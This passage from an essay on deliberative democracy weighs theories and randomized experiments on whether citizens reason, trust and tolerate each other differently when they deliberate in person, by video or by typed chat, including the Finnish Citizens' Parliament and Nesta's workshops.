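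The meta-analysis shows a very large effect of talking, but it didn't compare talking in a room with talking by telephone or on a screen, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from being in the same room. Mendelberg also warns that people may cooperate after a discussion because they have worked out that it benefits them, without caring any more about the others. And when two groups compete, discussion inside each group makes its members cooperate against the other group. If all the hauliers talk on the same coach to the meeting, they may reach the hall trusting each other more, but trusting the commuters no more than before.

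The sociologist of science Harry Collins, with Evans and other colleagues, argues in *The Face-to-Face Principle* (2022) that remote communication gives an illusion of intimacy but can't produce the deep trust on which science and democracy rely. The talk *Why do scientists burn jet fuel when they could email, skype or telephone?* lists reasons scientists still travel to meet each other, including building trust, passing on skills they can't put into words, and meeting people by chance. Chance meetings are the easiest of these to find in a mini-public. Participants who disagreed all morning queue for coffee together, while a video call normally ends when the session does. Mansbridge names the informal talk before and after town meetings as an important subject that nobody has studied.

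Collins and colleagues concede that modern societies would fail without remote communication, and that criminal conspiracies also rely on close face-to-face bonds. People who trust each other in a room may therefore still be unfair to those outside it.

### Greeting, rhetoric and stories

The philosopher Iris Marion Young thought many theorists had too narrow an idea of political talk. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she adds greeting, rhetoric and narrative to argument. Through greeting, or public acknowledgement, such as handshakes, small talk and thanking someone for coming, people show that they recognise each other as participants whom they have to answer. Rhetoric covers the tone, humour and imagery a speaker uses to reach a particular audience. Narrative lets people explain a situation their listeners have never been in, often when the two sides don't share enough premises to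 argue from.

Of the forms of speech Young defends, greeting depends most on meeting in person. A handshake has no close equivalent on a screen, and people who join a video call with their cameras off may never acknowledge each other. Rhetoric loses some of its force in text, but narrative works well in writing, as novels show. Young's argument therefore supports a wider range of speech, which meeting in a hall allows but does not guarantee. A chairperson who cuts off anecdotes and asks for "points on the motion" removes most of what Young values.

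Young wanted these forms of speech because she thought ordinary deliberation favoured people who already had the confidence and training to speak in an approved way.

### Who gets a hearing

People can be in the room and still have no influence. Young uses the term external exclusion for keeping people out of a discussion, and internal exclusion for ignoring, patronising or talking over them once they are in it. Choosing participants by lot reduces external exclusion, but internal exclusion can begin as soon as they sit down, because everyone in the room can see their age, sex, skin colour and clothes, and hear their accent when they speak.

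In "Against Deliberation" (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argues that calls for calm, rational discussion favour people who have learned to talk that way, usually those who already have the most power. She points to studies of American juries, where men and people of higher status talked more and were more likely to become foreman. She thinks better arguments can't fix this, because listeners may disregard people out of prejudice without either side noticing. She proposes that people give testimony about their own lives, without having to look for common ground first.

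Selby had similar problems. In the interview with Bryan and colleagues, Mansbridge says that the poorest residents feared ridicule, and that the friendly informality that put insiders at ease further marginalized outsiders. She concludes that "the open door is not enough". But as far as she knows, town meetings have never used trained facilitators or break-out groups of twelve or fewer. Selby is therefore better evidence about unmoderated assemblies than about mini-publics, which nearly always have moderators. Moderators can share out speaking time more evenly, although they can't make participants believe what they hear.

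In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's social group. This wrongs the speaker as a knower, and the listener loses information.

Suppose the haulier says the tax would cost her £6,000 a year, and two listeners each start with a credence of 0.4 that she is right. The first, a fair listener, thinks she would be six times as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false, so the odds rise from 2:3 to 12:3, a credence of 0.8. The second, put off by her accent, thinks she would be only one and a half times as likely to say it if it were true, so the odds rise only to 3:3, a credence of 0.5. The haulier had the same speaking time with both listeners, and a transcript would show no disrespect. If the group has no other source on hauliers'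 costs, its decision will rest on worse information.

Fricker also describes hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the shared concepts to make sense of an experience, usually because those who have the experience have had little say in shaping those concepts. For example, transport surveys long split the trips people make to look after others across several categories. The planner Inés Sánchez de Madariaga coined the term "mobility of care" for these trips. Before that, a woman who drove her children to school, her father to the clinic and then herself to work might have struggled to explain to a meeting why a new commuter bus was no use to her.

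Anonymous text protects against some testimonial injustice, since readers can't judge a speaker by her accent. But the haulier's claim is persuasive partly because she is a haulier. If she doesn't say so, readers have no reason to believe she knows what a lorry costs to run, but if she does, they can apply any prejudice they have about hauliers. Text doesn't supply a missing concept, though it perhaps gives her longer to find the words. Scudder (2015) argues that fair procedures for speaking aren't enough without citizens who are disposed to listen, and no choice of channel creates that disposition.

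### Keeping quiet and going to extremes

Mansbridge found that many people in Selby stayed away from the meeting because they disliked conflict. Groups accustomed to consensus also find it hard to admit that their members' interests differ, so they may keep things as they are or informally pressure a minority into going along. Mansbridge later warned in The American Prospect (1990) that the shift from "I" to "we" in deliberation can hide subtle forms of control. The empathy she hopes for can also lead to the conformity she fears, because people who care what others in the room feel find it harder to oppose them.

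*Hearing the Other Side* (2006), by the political scientist Diana Mutz, examines this discomfort outside meetings. Mutz found that people who regularly hear opposing views know more of the reasons for those views and tend to be more tolerant, but are less likely to take part in politics. Some become unsure what they think, while others don't want to offend friends on either side.

Neighbours who depend on each other have good reason to be civil, but they may have equally good reason to keep their opinions to themselves. Strangers at a mini-public have less to lose by disagreeing, which may be an advantage of choosing participants by lottery rather than by neighbourhood. *Deliberative Distortions* also cautions against treating everyday political talk as evidence about deliberation, because most of it takes place among like-minded people who avoid subjects they disagree on. A moderator who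 asks for the other side's view makes disagreement harder to avoid.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in "The Law of Group Polarization" that there is reason to doubt that deliberation leads to better judgments, because like-minded groups drift to extremes. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, simulated juries inclined to punish a company harshly became harsher after deliberating, and lenient ones became more lenient.

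Mendelberg gives two explanations for why like-minded people become more committed to their view after discussing it. The first is informational and close to Mercier and Landemore's. Suppose five supporters of the fuel tax each know two arguments for it that the others don't, and all know the same argument against it. After an hour of discussion, each knows ten arguments for the tax and still only one against, so it is reasonable for them to become more confident. The second explanation is social. People like to appear at least as committed as the rest of the group, so those who discover they are only average take a stronger position.

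Only the social explanation of polarization gives a reason to expect worse results in person than online, because it depends on people watching each other. The informational explanation applies wherever people exchange arguments. Mini-publics reduce polarization through mixed groups and balanced briefings, whether they meet in person or online. Sunstein sees some value in like-minded groups, since people who are ignored in mixed groups may need to talk among themselves first. This is close to Sanders's worry, and it is a reason not to assume that bringing a mixed group together in one room is always best.

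### Four theories of communication media

The arguments so far distinguish only between meeting in the same room and not doing so. Communication researchers have tried to identify what each channel changes, mostly with business meetings and computer networks in mind.

John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie (1976) defined **social presence** as how strongly a medium makes the other person stand out as a person. They measured it by asking people to rate media on scales such as cold to warm and impersonal to personal. Talking in person ranks highest, followed by video, voice and then writing. The theory predicts less warmth and trust at each step down, but it does not predict worse reasoning and may predict better reasoning. In simulated pay negotiations that the psychologists Ian Morley and Geoffrey Stephenson ran around 1970, the side with the stronger case did better over an audio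 link than in person, perhaps because the negotiators focused less on each other and more on the case.

Richard Daft and Robert Lengel's media richness theory (1986) ranks media by how quickly they let people reach a shared understanding, which depends on fast feedback, the number of cues, everyday language, and how personal the exchange is. It distinguishes uncertainty, where people lack information, from equivocality, where they have the information but interpret it in conflicting ways. A document is enough to reduce uncertainty, but equivocality calls for a rich medium, ideally a conversation in person. A debate about a fuel tax involves both. Participants can read how much the tax would raise, but they will probably need to talk about what "fair to rural drivers" means. The theory therefore predicts that groups that deliberate by text will do as well on a knowledge quiz as groups that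 meet in person, but will understand their opponents less well. The theory was developed to explain how managers should choose media, and later experiments have often failed to find the predicted gains from matching the medium to the task.

**Social identity and deindividuation.** Russell Spears, Martin Lea, Stephen Reicher and Tom Postmes proposed that anonymity shifts people's attention from individuals to the groups they belong to, so it can increase group pressure. Psychologists had previously thought that anonymity made people lose their sense of self and their restraint, which they called deindividuation. The newer theory predicts that if an anonymous chat labels everyone as a supporter or an opponent of a tax, each side will conform more to its own camp and stereotype the other. If the chat addresses everyone as residents of the same town, anonymity should strengthen that common identity.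 In a 1990 experiment by Spears, Lea and Stephen Lee, students who discussed issues by computer moved furthest toward their group's norm when they couldn't see each other and the researchers had stressed their group membership.

**Social information processing.** Joseph Walther (1992) argued that people who can't see each other form impressions from the cues they do have, such as word choice and the timing of replies. They can become as close as people who meet, but it takes longer because text carries less social information per minute. At 150 words a minute for speech and 40 for typing, an hour's conversation takes nearly four hours to type. Walther therefore predicts that after one evening, people chatting by text will trust each other less than people who met in person, but that the gap will shrink over several weeks. Researchers who ran only one short session would find the gap and could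 wrongly attribute it to the medium rather than the lack of time.

None of the four theories deals directly with tolerance, so the table's predictions about it are inferences that rely on Mutz's link between knowing opponents' reasons and tolerating those opponents. Each prediction compares a mode with a moderated discussion in one room, with the same participants and materials.

| Mode | Reasoning | Trust | Tolerance |
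|---|---|---|---|
| Video call | about the same | slightly lower (social presence) | about the same, since people still hear opponents' reasons |
| Text chat under real names | same on facts, worse on contested meanings (media richness) | lower in one session, catching up over weeks (social information processing) | about the same if people read each other's reasons |
| Anonymous chat | less prejudice against speakers, but weaker testimony (Fricker); more conformity if labels stress the two camps (social identity) | low between individuals, higher among people who share a salient identity | lower if labels stress the two camps, higher if they stress a common identity |

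## Experiments that assign groups to a room or a screen

In November 2023, 671 Finns were randomly assigned to spend a weekend discussing fuel taxes and drug policy either in a Helsinki hotel or online from home. Random assignment matters because Americans who deliberate online are more likely to be young, male and white, according to a national survey reported in *Online versus face-to-face deliberation* (Baek, Wojcieszak and Delli Carpini, 2012). Few experiments have used random assignment to compare in-person and online deliberation, and "online" has meant video in some of them and voice or typed chat in others.

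### The Finnish Citizens' Parliament

Researchers from Åbo Akademi, Tampere and Stanford universities organised the event with the Finnish parliament and the public innovation fund Sitra. They invited a stratified random sample of 30,000 people, and 2,333 volunteered, according to their report, *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024). They then chose a group of volunteers that roughly matched the population by sex, age, education, language and electoral district, and paid each person €200.

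In this Deliberative Poll, groups of about ten discussed four citizens' initiatives, proposals that reach parliament if they collect 50,000 signatures. The initiatives would allow a trial of supervised rooms for drug users, legalise cannabis, adjust the fuel tax to keep fuel prices moderate, and abolish a tax on diesel vehicles.

The lottery sent 200 people to the hotel, 234 to Zoom groups with a human moderator, and 237 to a Stanford platform without one. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) describes how the platform manages the speaking queue and agenda. Everyone online appeared on camera under their own name. The hotel and Zoom groups had the same trained moderators, briefing and timetable, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of meeting online rather than in person. The automated groups differed from the Zoom groups in both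 moderator and software.

Jäske (2024), one of the researchers, presented the averages below in January 2024, before the team finished its analysis. Support for each proposal is on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Measure, before → after | Hotel | Zoom, human moderator | Online, automated moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow supervised drug rooms | 5.7 → 6.7 | 5.4 → 5.9 | 5.5 → 6.2 |
| Legalise cannabis | 4.1 → 5.6 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 4.1 → 5.4 |
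| Keep fuel prices moderate | 7.0 → 5.2 | 7.3 → 5.9 | 7.5 → 7.1 |
| Abolish the diesel tax | 6.0 → 4.2 | 6.2 → 5.0 | 6.2 → 5.5 |
| Correct answers on the quiz | 30% → 54% | 32% → 58% | 31% → 51% |

In *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Herne and Grönlund conclude that opinions moved in the same direction and grew less polarized in all three modes, and that the mode did not affect the outcomes overall, apart from "slight differences" in the degree of change. The averages support the conclusion about direction, but "slight" seems too weak a word for the differences in size. Across the four proposals, opinions moved by an average of 1.5 points in the hotel, 1.0 on Zoom and 0.8 in the automated groups. The hotel groups changed most on every proposal, and the automated groups hardly moved on fuel prices.

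A bigger shift isn't necessarily better. The Zoom groups learned at least as much as the hotel groups, so knowledge of the facts on the quiz doesn't seem to explain the hotel groups' larger shift. That shift may come from something a factual quiz can't measure, like hearing a rural driver describe the trip to work, or from wanting to fit in with people one has just had dinner with. Participants reported little pressure to agree (2.1 on a scale from 0 to 10), but people don't always notice that kind of pressure.

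Satisfaction also differed by mode. Grönlund and colleagues report that 95 percent of the hotel participants were very or fairly satisfied with the event, against 93 percent on Zoom and 83 percent with the automated moderator. The gap between hotel and Zoom was much larger among those who were very satisfied, at 70 percent against 46 percent. People in the automated groups gave the lowest ratings for being heard and for daring to say what they really thought.

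Hotel participants also reported a larger gain in understanding other people's perspectives. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that the setting did not affect people's chance to form an opinion but did affect how constructive and respectful the discussion was. This roughly matches social presence theory, which predicts the same reasoning over video but slightly less warmth than in person. Ratings were high in every mode, however.

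There is much less evidence about trust. The surveys covered political trust, affective polarization and political efficacy (people's sense that they can understand and influence politics). *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues* (Backström, Grönlund and colleagues) examines whether trust, efficacy and perspective-taking developed similarly in the three modes, but neither its abstract nor the main report gives results by mode for trust or efficacy. The finding that views grew less polarized concerns policy opinions, so it doesn't show that opponents came to like each other more.

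Uneven attendance could also have biased the comparison. Jäske notes that few people failed to appear, but Grönlund and colleagues do not report drop-out separately for each mode. Fewer people took part at the hotel, perhaps because the journey put some off, or perhaps only because the organisers had planned fewer places there.

### How large a difference the Finnish experiment could miss

Two of the four hypotheses in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, a Finnish study by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, were that opinion change and knowledge gains would not differ between modes. The abstract gives no threshold below which a gap would count as no difference, so a non-significant result can't confirm either hypothesis.

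It is possible to work out roughly what the experiment could have detected. For two modes with n people in each, the smallest difference that a study has an 80 percent chance of finding, in standard deviations, is:

Detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance test, and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, called power. Splitting 671 people evenly among three modes gives about 224 per mode, and the smallest detectable difference is 0.26 standard deviations. But the participants sat in groups of ten. Assuming 5 percent of the variation in outcomes lies between groups, each mode provides only as much information as about 154 independent people (224/1.45), and the smallest detectable difference rises to 0.32.

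If quiz scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 0.32 standard deviations is about 6 points, a quarter of what the hotel groups learned. If people really learned 6 points less in one mode than in another, the experiment would fail to detect the difference one time in five. It would fail to detect a 3-point difference about seven times in ten.

If opinions on the 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of three points, also an assumption, the smallest detectable difference is about one point. Adjusting for what each person thought beforehand lowers this to about 0.7 of a point, if the correlation between people's answers before and after is 0.7. In the table, the hotel groups moved further than the Zoom groups by 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 of a point. Each of these differences is below the threshold, but taken together, opinions moved 50% further in the hotel than on Zoom.

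So a test that finds no mode effect on these opinions could still have missed quite a large one. All four gaps point the same way, which is some evidence of a real difference, but they aren't independent because the same people in the same groups answered all four questions. Halving the detectable difference would take four times as many participants, or about 900 in each mode.

### Nesta's workshops on AI in public services

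The British innovation foundation Nesta ran a smaller test between July and November 2025. Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* describes 36 workshops on the use of AI in public services, 18 online and 18 in person in Newcastle, Birmingham and London. Nesta randomly assigned 280 people to the workshops, which all lasted three and a half hours and had the same content and core team of facilitators. All the workshops also used Nesta's own digital platform, Zeitgeist, so even the in-person ones involved screens. Keeping these conditions the same makes the comparison clean, but may make it a weaker test of what a traditional meeting offers.

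Participants enjoyed Nesta's in-person workshops more than its online ones, rating them 9.26 out of 10 against 8.75. Nesta found no significant difference in the other three outcomes it compared, which were the rated quality of the discussion, how effective participants thought the process was, and how much their attitudes to AI changed. Those attitudes became more positive by an average of 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Nesta's statistical model accounted for the grouping of participants into workshops.

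The quality rating had little room to show a difference between the formats because the average was 4.76 out of 5. If one format had scored a perfect 5, the other would still have averaged about 4.5. The rating combined answers on whether everyone could contribute, whether people could explain differing views and whether participants listened to each other. People tend to say everyone had a chance to speak when they are asked right after a pleasant workshop.

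The difference a study can detect depends on how widely answers to each question vary, so detecting a half-point difference in enjoyment doesn't support Nesta's argument that any difference its experiment missed elsewhere is probably smaller. With 140 people per format, almost eight to a workshop, and the same assumed 5 percent of variation between groups, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.39 standard deviations, larger than in Finland. If shifts on one of the attitude questions had a standard deviation of one point, Nesta could easily have missed a gap between the formats as big as the average shift.

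Nesta concludes that the extra enjoyment will rarely justify the cost of meeting in person. It runs the platform and offers to design deliberations for paying clients, so it has an interest in online workshops doing well. It acknowledges that the results may not hold on Zoom or Teams and that meeting in person may still be better for sensitive subjects or for building trusting relationships. The only trust the experiment measured was trust in the public sector's use of AI, so it does not show whether participants came to trust each other more in one format than in the other.

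Kaisa Herne of the Finnish team also argues from cost. In *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* (Lovio), she calls the results promising because automated online discussion is considerably cheaper. The savings come with a small loss in enjoyment, which hardly matters if the organisers want a snapshot of informed opinion, but might if they hope people will come back next year or speak well of the process to their neighbours.

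### The first online Deliberative Poll

Both recent experiments revisit a comparison that researchers first made on a national scale in 2003, a few weeks before the United States invaded Iraq. Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar (2004), in *Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy*, compare two Deliberative Polls on the same subject with identical briefing papers. One brought people to Philadelphia for a weekend in January. The other had 280 people talk online in moderated groups for an hour twice a week, over four weeks spanning Christmas. The researchers gave a computer to anyone who lacked one. They chose voice over text because they thought typing would intimidate participants with weaker literacy and voice would allow more of the bonding they had seen in person.

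Participants were not randomly assigned to the two modes. The Philadelphia sample was newly recruited, while the online sample came from a survey company's standing panel, and their initial views differed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Philadelphia participants gave protecting human rights abroad a priority of 0.70 before they began, and the online participants gave it 0.58. The experts, most of the moderators and the hours also differed. The two polls are therefore better evidence that a Deliberative Poll can work online than of how much meeting online rather than in person affects the results.

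Opinions moved in broadly similar ways in the two polls. Views changed significantly on seven of nine policy topics in Philadelphia and six of nine online, and the polls did not show significant changes in opposite directions on any topic. Stanford University's press release, *First-ever online deliberative poll reveals informed opinions on worldwide issues*, reported that the results "closely match". That summary is generous, because the size of the change differed significantly on eight of the nine topics and knowledge gains were much larger in Philadelphia. Participants there answered about 12 percentage points more of the quiz correctly afterwards, compared with about 4 online. Relative to control groups who had not deliberated, the gains were 14.6 points in Philadelphia and 6.3 online.

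Eight hours of talk in short instalments is less than a weekend of it, so the difference in learning may have had little to do with meeting online. Luskin and colleagues suggest that a longer online poll could overtake a weekend in person. In a later abstract, *Online versus Face-to-Face Deliberation*, Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar say they expect online effects to be similar but smaller. The Finnish results fit that expectation for opinions but not for knowledge, since people who had the same weekend on Zoom learned just as much as those in the hotel.

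Luskin and colleagues also checked whether the people who knew most at the end had moved their opinions in the same direction as the overall shift. Among topics where opinions had shifted overall, this link was significant on five of six online and one of seven in Philadelphia. The researchers guess that, with war approaching, the Philadelphia groups argued more emotionally and mostly about Iraq, which the quiz hardly covered. Another possible explanation is that people in a room respond more to one another and less to the facts. This is consistent with the Finnish results, where the hotel groups changed their opinions more than the Zoom groups but did not learn more.

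Opinions within a group drew closer together about 73 percent of the time in Philadelphia and 64 percent online. About two thirds of the Philadelphia groups moved further toward the end of the scale they already leaned toward, compared with about half of the online groups. These results fit the idea that part of group polarization comes from people watching each other, but the evidence is thin, with 24 groups in one poll and 15 in the other. When the researchers measured extremity against the average opinion of all participants instead of the middle of the scale, only about 40 percent of groups became more extreme in either mode.

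### Typed chat

The remaining experiments mostly used text. Min (2007), in *Online vs. Face-to-Face Deliberation*, randomly assigned 81 students at an American university to discuss in person (27), discuss in a chat room (24) or only answer the survey (30). The groups discussed whether students should be allowed to carry concealed handguns on campus. The same moderator led all six groups for 90 minutes each. The chat participants used their real names but sat scattered around a computer lab, where they couldn't see who was who.

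On a seven-question quiz, students who had met in person scored 5.7, those in the chat 5.8 and the control group 3.9. Political efficacy also rose by similar amounts in both discussion groups. Hardly anyone's opinion on guns changed. These results fit media richness theory, which predicts that text is good enough for passing on facts. However, the control group had not read the briefing materials, so all of the learning could have come from reading them.

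Min reports one apparent advantage for meeting in person over online chat, in students' willingness to take part in campus politics, but there is no good evidence that the two modes differed. Students who met in person were significantly more willing than the control group, and the chat students were not. But the in-person group averaged 21.5 and the chat group 20.5 on a scale that runs to 28, and the spread of scores Min gives implies a margin of error of about two points either way on that difference.

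The difference in perceived respect is harder to dismiss. In-person students gave an average rating of 6.2 out of 7 for whether discussants had respected differing viewpoints, and chat students gave 5.0. Min read the transcripts informally and noticed that the chat groups were more candid and had more heated debates. With three groups per mode, one bad-tempered chat could account for much of the difference in ratings.

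Some students did not show up and others switched sessions at the last minute, which may have undone part of the random assignment. To address this, Min had a computer reshuffle the scores among the conditions 100,000 times, and few reshuffles produced differences as large as the real ones. This is a sound way to show that the conditions differed by more than chance, but it can't show whether the absent students were like the ones who came.

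Stromer-Galley, Bryant and Bimber (2015), in *Context and Medium Matter*, randomly assigned 70 students to ten groups of seven, five in a meeting room and five in a chat, to discuss clean air policy and police search powers. They lost some recordings, so they analysed what people said in four groups of each kind. They distinguished polite disagreement, which begins with something like "I agree, but", from bold disagreement, such as a flat "no".

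Stromer-Galley and colleagues found that students who typed to each other in a chat disagreed less often and less boldly than students who met in person, contrary to the usual picture of the internet. The chat groups also dropped their disagreements sooner, although they swore more. One in-person group had 40 bold disagreements and another had 18, while no chat group had more than 14.

The transcripts suggest why. In a chat, several conversations run at the same time. In one group, a student typed "I don't think that's true" when three claims were on the screen. It was hard to tell which one he meant, but nobody asked, and the group moved on. Another student complained of being confused by too many questions at once. Two of the chat groups began voting to find out what everyone thought, and one of them spent 28 percent of its messages on votes, with little discussion of people's reasons.

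If people learn from opponents mainly by making them answer objections, as Mill and Mercier and Sperber suppose, this is a real drawback. A fuel tax supporter who types an objection and gets no reply doesn't learn how an opponent would answer it. The finding rests on eight groups of students, and two talkative groups account for much of the difference in bold disagreement. Stromer-Galley and colleagues had no video of the in-person groups, so they couldn't check whether a smile softened a flat "no".

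Their result seems to contradict Min's impression of heated chat, but *Online Social Regulation*, an experiment by Roos, Koudenburg and Postmes, suggests how both could be right. In it, 32 groups of three discussed controversial topics both by chat and in person. Each group also had a fourth member whom the researchers had told to voice a right-wing opinion the others would probably reject. In the chat, people responded to each other less and expressed themselves less ambiguously. They also felt that the others were ignoring them and had lost some inhibitions. Chat may therefore contain less disagreement than talk and still feel ruder, because it lacks the hedges and half-agreements that keep a spoken argument friendly, and because people take silence for contempt when the conversation may simply have moved on.

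None of this applies directly to video calls, where people take turns and see each other's faces. But it suggests that "online" is too broad a category to judge as a whole. Respect and sustained argument were weaker in typed chat, while recent video groups had results close to those of in-person groups.

### Who does the talking

Sanders's complaint that high-status people dominate deliberation prompts the question of whether deliberating online makes participation more equal. The largest body of evidence on this comes from the Community Forum, a project of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. In 2012 researchers randomly assigned people in four parts of the country to one of four ways of deliberating or to reading the materials alone. The topic was whether patients and doctors should be free to make any medical decision regardless of the evidence, or whether society should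 set limits. The discussions involved 961 people, some in a single two-hour meeting, some over two and a half days, and some in four online sessions by voice.

Researchers measured how equally people spoke by counting each person's words and calculating a Gini index for each session. The index is 0 if everyone speaks equally and 1 if one person does all the talking. The online voice sessions (0.44) were about as unequal as the longest in-person format, the two-and-a-half-day panels (0.45), and somewhat more unequal than the shortest, the two-hour meetings (0.35). In a group of ten, an index of 0.44 could mean that the three most talkative people speak 58 percent of the words and the three quietest 8 percent. At 0.35, the shares could be 52 and 12 percent.

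White participants spoke more and Black participants less in both the online voice sessions and the two-hour meetings. Adjusting for age and education closed the gap in the meetings but not online. The online gap is not enough evidence to blame the channel, because the online sessions also had the least active moderators. In a format that combined in-person meetings with an online message board, women who posted on the board wrote as much as the men who did, but the same women spoke less than the men in the meetings. However, a small share of people wrote most of the messages on the board.

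Black participants rated most of the formats as more equal than white participants did, even where they had said less. People's impressions are therefore a poor guide to who gets heard, which is another reason not to judge a discussion's fairness by satisfaction scores like Nesta's. Surveys of people who have used both modes have the same weakness. Word counts are limited too, because they can't show whether anyone believed the quiet participants.

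### From organised events to everyday talk

A meta-analysis could combine these experiments and narrow the uncertainty. In *Deliberation and polarization*, Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues announce one on whether deliberation makes people more or less polarized. They list online versus in-person discussion among the possible reasons earlier studies conflict, along with the topic, the length of the event and the presence of experts, but their abstract gives no estimate for any of these. Pooling the results on mode would be awkward in any case, because an average over a student chat in 2006 and a Zoom weekend in 2023 would not describe either one.

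In direct comparisons of organised events, people who deliberate by video with good materials and a human moderator learn about as much as people who meet in person, and their opinions move in the same direction, though perhaps less far. They enjoy it a little less and may understand one another a little less well. There is too little evidence to say whether they trust each other as much.

These experiments use random assignment to make the in-person and online groups similar, so they can't show what happens when the medium determines whom people meet, as it can in everyday political talk. Someone may argue about fuel tax in person with a brother-in-law and online with strangers who replied to a post because it annoyed them. Those conversations differ mostly because of who is talking and why.

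Participants are also unusual. Fewer than 8 percent of invited Finns volunteered, and random assignment works only with people willing to meet either in person or online. The experiments probably miss people who would join a discussion online but never travel to one, though reaching them is one of the main reasons to hold discussions online.

Moderation may matter even more. In Finland and in Nesta's workshops, a person or software made sure that quiet participants got a turn, and participants had read the case for both sides. Typical arguments online or in a pub have none of this. A fair experiment on everyday talk would have to let people talk without moderation or briefing, both online and in person, for long enough to become friends or fall out. Almost all of these experiments lasted a few hours or a weekend. The online poll of 2003 ran for a month, but Luskin and colleagues left for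 later analysis whether its participants came to understand and empathise with one another as people do in person.

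## Experiments comparing discussion with thinking alone

A member of the fuel tax group could also stay at home, watch the same videos, read the same cases for and against, and work through the same questions alone. Goodin would expect that person to reason about as well as those who talked, while Mercier and Sperber would expect that person to do worse. If Goodin is right, a human partner adds little to reasoning, and it also matters less whether people meet in a hall or on a video call.

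Few studies directly compare discussion with thinking alone. Researchers more often compare people who deliberated with people who only filled in a survey, or who received reading material they may never have opened. A fair test needs a comparison group whose members spend time thinking about the issue on their own.

### Immigration reform, alone or in a chat

In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues randomly assigned constituents of two Republican US senators, Mike Crapo of Idaho and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, to consider immigration reform in one of three ways. The experiment ran between August and October 2017, and the researchers analysed the answers of 402 people. The senators took no part in the sessions, but participants knew that the senators would receive a report on the results.

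Of the 402 participants, 198 joined one of 39 moderated text chats with two to nine members. They watched short videos, ranked six policies, and discussed the pros and cons of three approaches: a path to citizenship, tighter border security and stricter rules on employment. Another 102 worked alone through a questionnaire that copied the chat step by step, with the same videos and trade-offs, and couldn't click ahead until some time had passed. The last 102, the control group, had access to the same materials but could skip them.

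Everyone then answered 41 questions, which the researchers grouped into nine outcomes. These covered what people thought of the session and whether they felt it had changed their minds, what they knew, what emotions they felt about immigration, and their civic attitudes. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who thought alone scored an average of 3.3 points higher than the control group (95 percent interval 1.5 to 5.2), and people who discussed scored 5.8 points higher (4.3 to 7.4). The researchers therefore described the effect of discussion as "almost double" that of thinking alone. The gap of 2.5 points is unlikely to be chance, but both effects are small. One step on a five-point question is worth 25 points, so a 5.8-point gain is equivalent to almost one participant in four moving up a step, and a 3.3-point gain to one in eight.

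The table gives the gains over the control group for the four outcomes on which the two groups differed most clearly or most surprisingly.

| Outcome | Thinking alone | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the session | 4 | 10 |
| Sense of having learned or changed one's mind | 5 | 9 |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | 3 | 9 |
| Correct answers on a quiz | 7 | 4 |

The differences between discussing and thinking alone on the other five outcomes (anxiety, anger, trust in government, and two kinds of political efficacy) could easily be due to chance. Neither activity made people less angry about immigration.

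The advantage of discussion therefore lies mostly in how people felt about the session and the issue. The overall figures are close to simple averages of the nine outcomes, so satisfaction, perceived change and enthusiasm account for nearly three quarters of the 2.5-point gap. All three are self-reports. People may sincerely say that an hour of conversation changed their minds when their opinions haven't changed, and none of the nine outcomes compares opinions before and after. On the six-question quiz, the only measure with right answers, people who thought alone scored about a fifth of a question higher. That difference is well within chance, so neither group has a demonstrated advantage in knowledge.

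The chats also lasted 45 minutes to an hour, while the questionnaires took 10 to 20 minutes. People who discussed immigration spent around three times as long on it, and that extra time, rather than the conversation, could explain part of the gap. Minozzi and colleagues accept that depth of thought may have contributed, but are confident that talking had an effect of its own. The experiment can't settle this because no group thought alone for an hour.

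Joining a chat at a fixed time also takes more effort than filling in a questionnaire at any time. The researchers weighted the answers so that the groups matched on traits such as age, party and interest in politics, but weighting can't correct for traits nobody measured, such as enjoying the company of strangers. Another 32 people, about one in seven, took part in the chats but never completed the survey. If they were the people who disliked the chats, the satisfaction scores are too high.

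Participants in the experiment talked by typed chat, not in person. The students studied by Stromer-Galley and colleagues dropped their disagreements soonest in typed chat, so discussion in a room or on video might have had a larger advantage over thinking alone. It might equally have brought more of the pressure and unequal speaking time that critics of deliberation worry about.

### Whether some people gain less

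Sanders's objection implies that people whom others ignore may gain less from discussion than from thinking alone. Minozzi and colleagues tested this by education, race, gender and dislike of conflict, and found no group for whom thinking alone was clearly better. Discussion's advantage was 3 points among people without a college degree and 2 among graduates, and 4 points among non-white participants and 2 among white participants. It was 3 points among people who minded conflict least and 2 among those who minded it most.

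In groups with equal numbers of men and women, discussion had a 2-point advantage over thinking alone for both. The advantage seemed to shrink for people whose gender was in the minority. The researchers estimate that in a group of five, a lone woman would gain 1 point from discussion and the four men would gain 4. A lone man would gain 1 point and the four women would gain 3.

The researchers acknowledge that these tests could only have detected very large differences. About 81 percent of the participants had a degree, which leaves about 38 people without one in the chats and 19 in the questionnaire group. The interval for their advantage runs from −1 to 7 points, so discussion may have harmed them slightly or helped them more than it helped anyone else. Others in the chats also saw only their first names and typed messages. People whose accents count against them in a hall would have had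 an easier time in this chat, and we couldn't tell from their satisfaction with it whether anyone believed them.

### Opinions that change before the discussion starts

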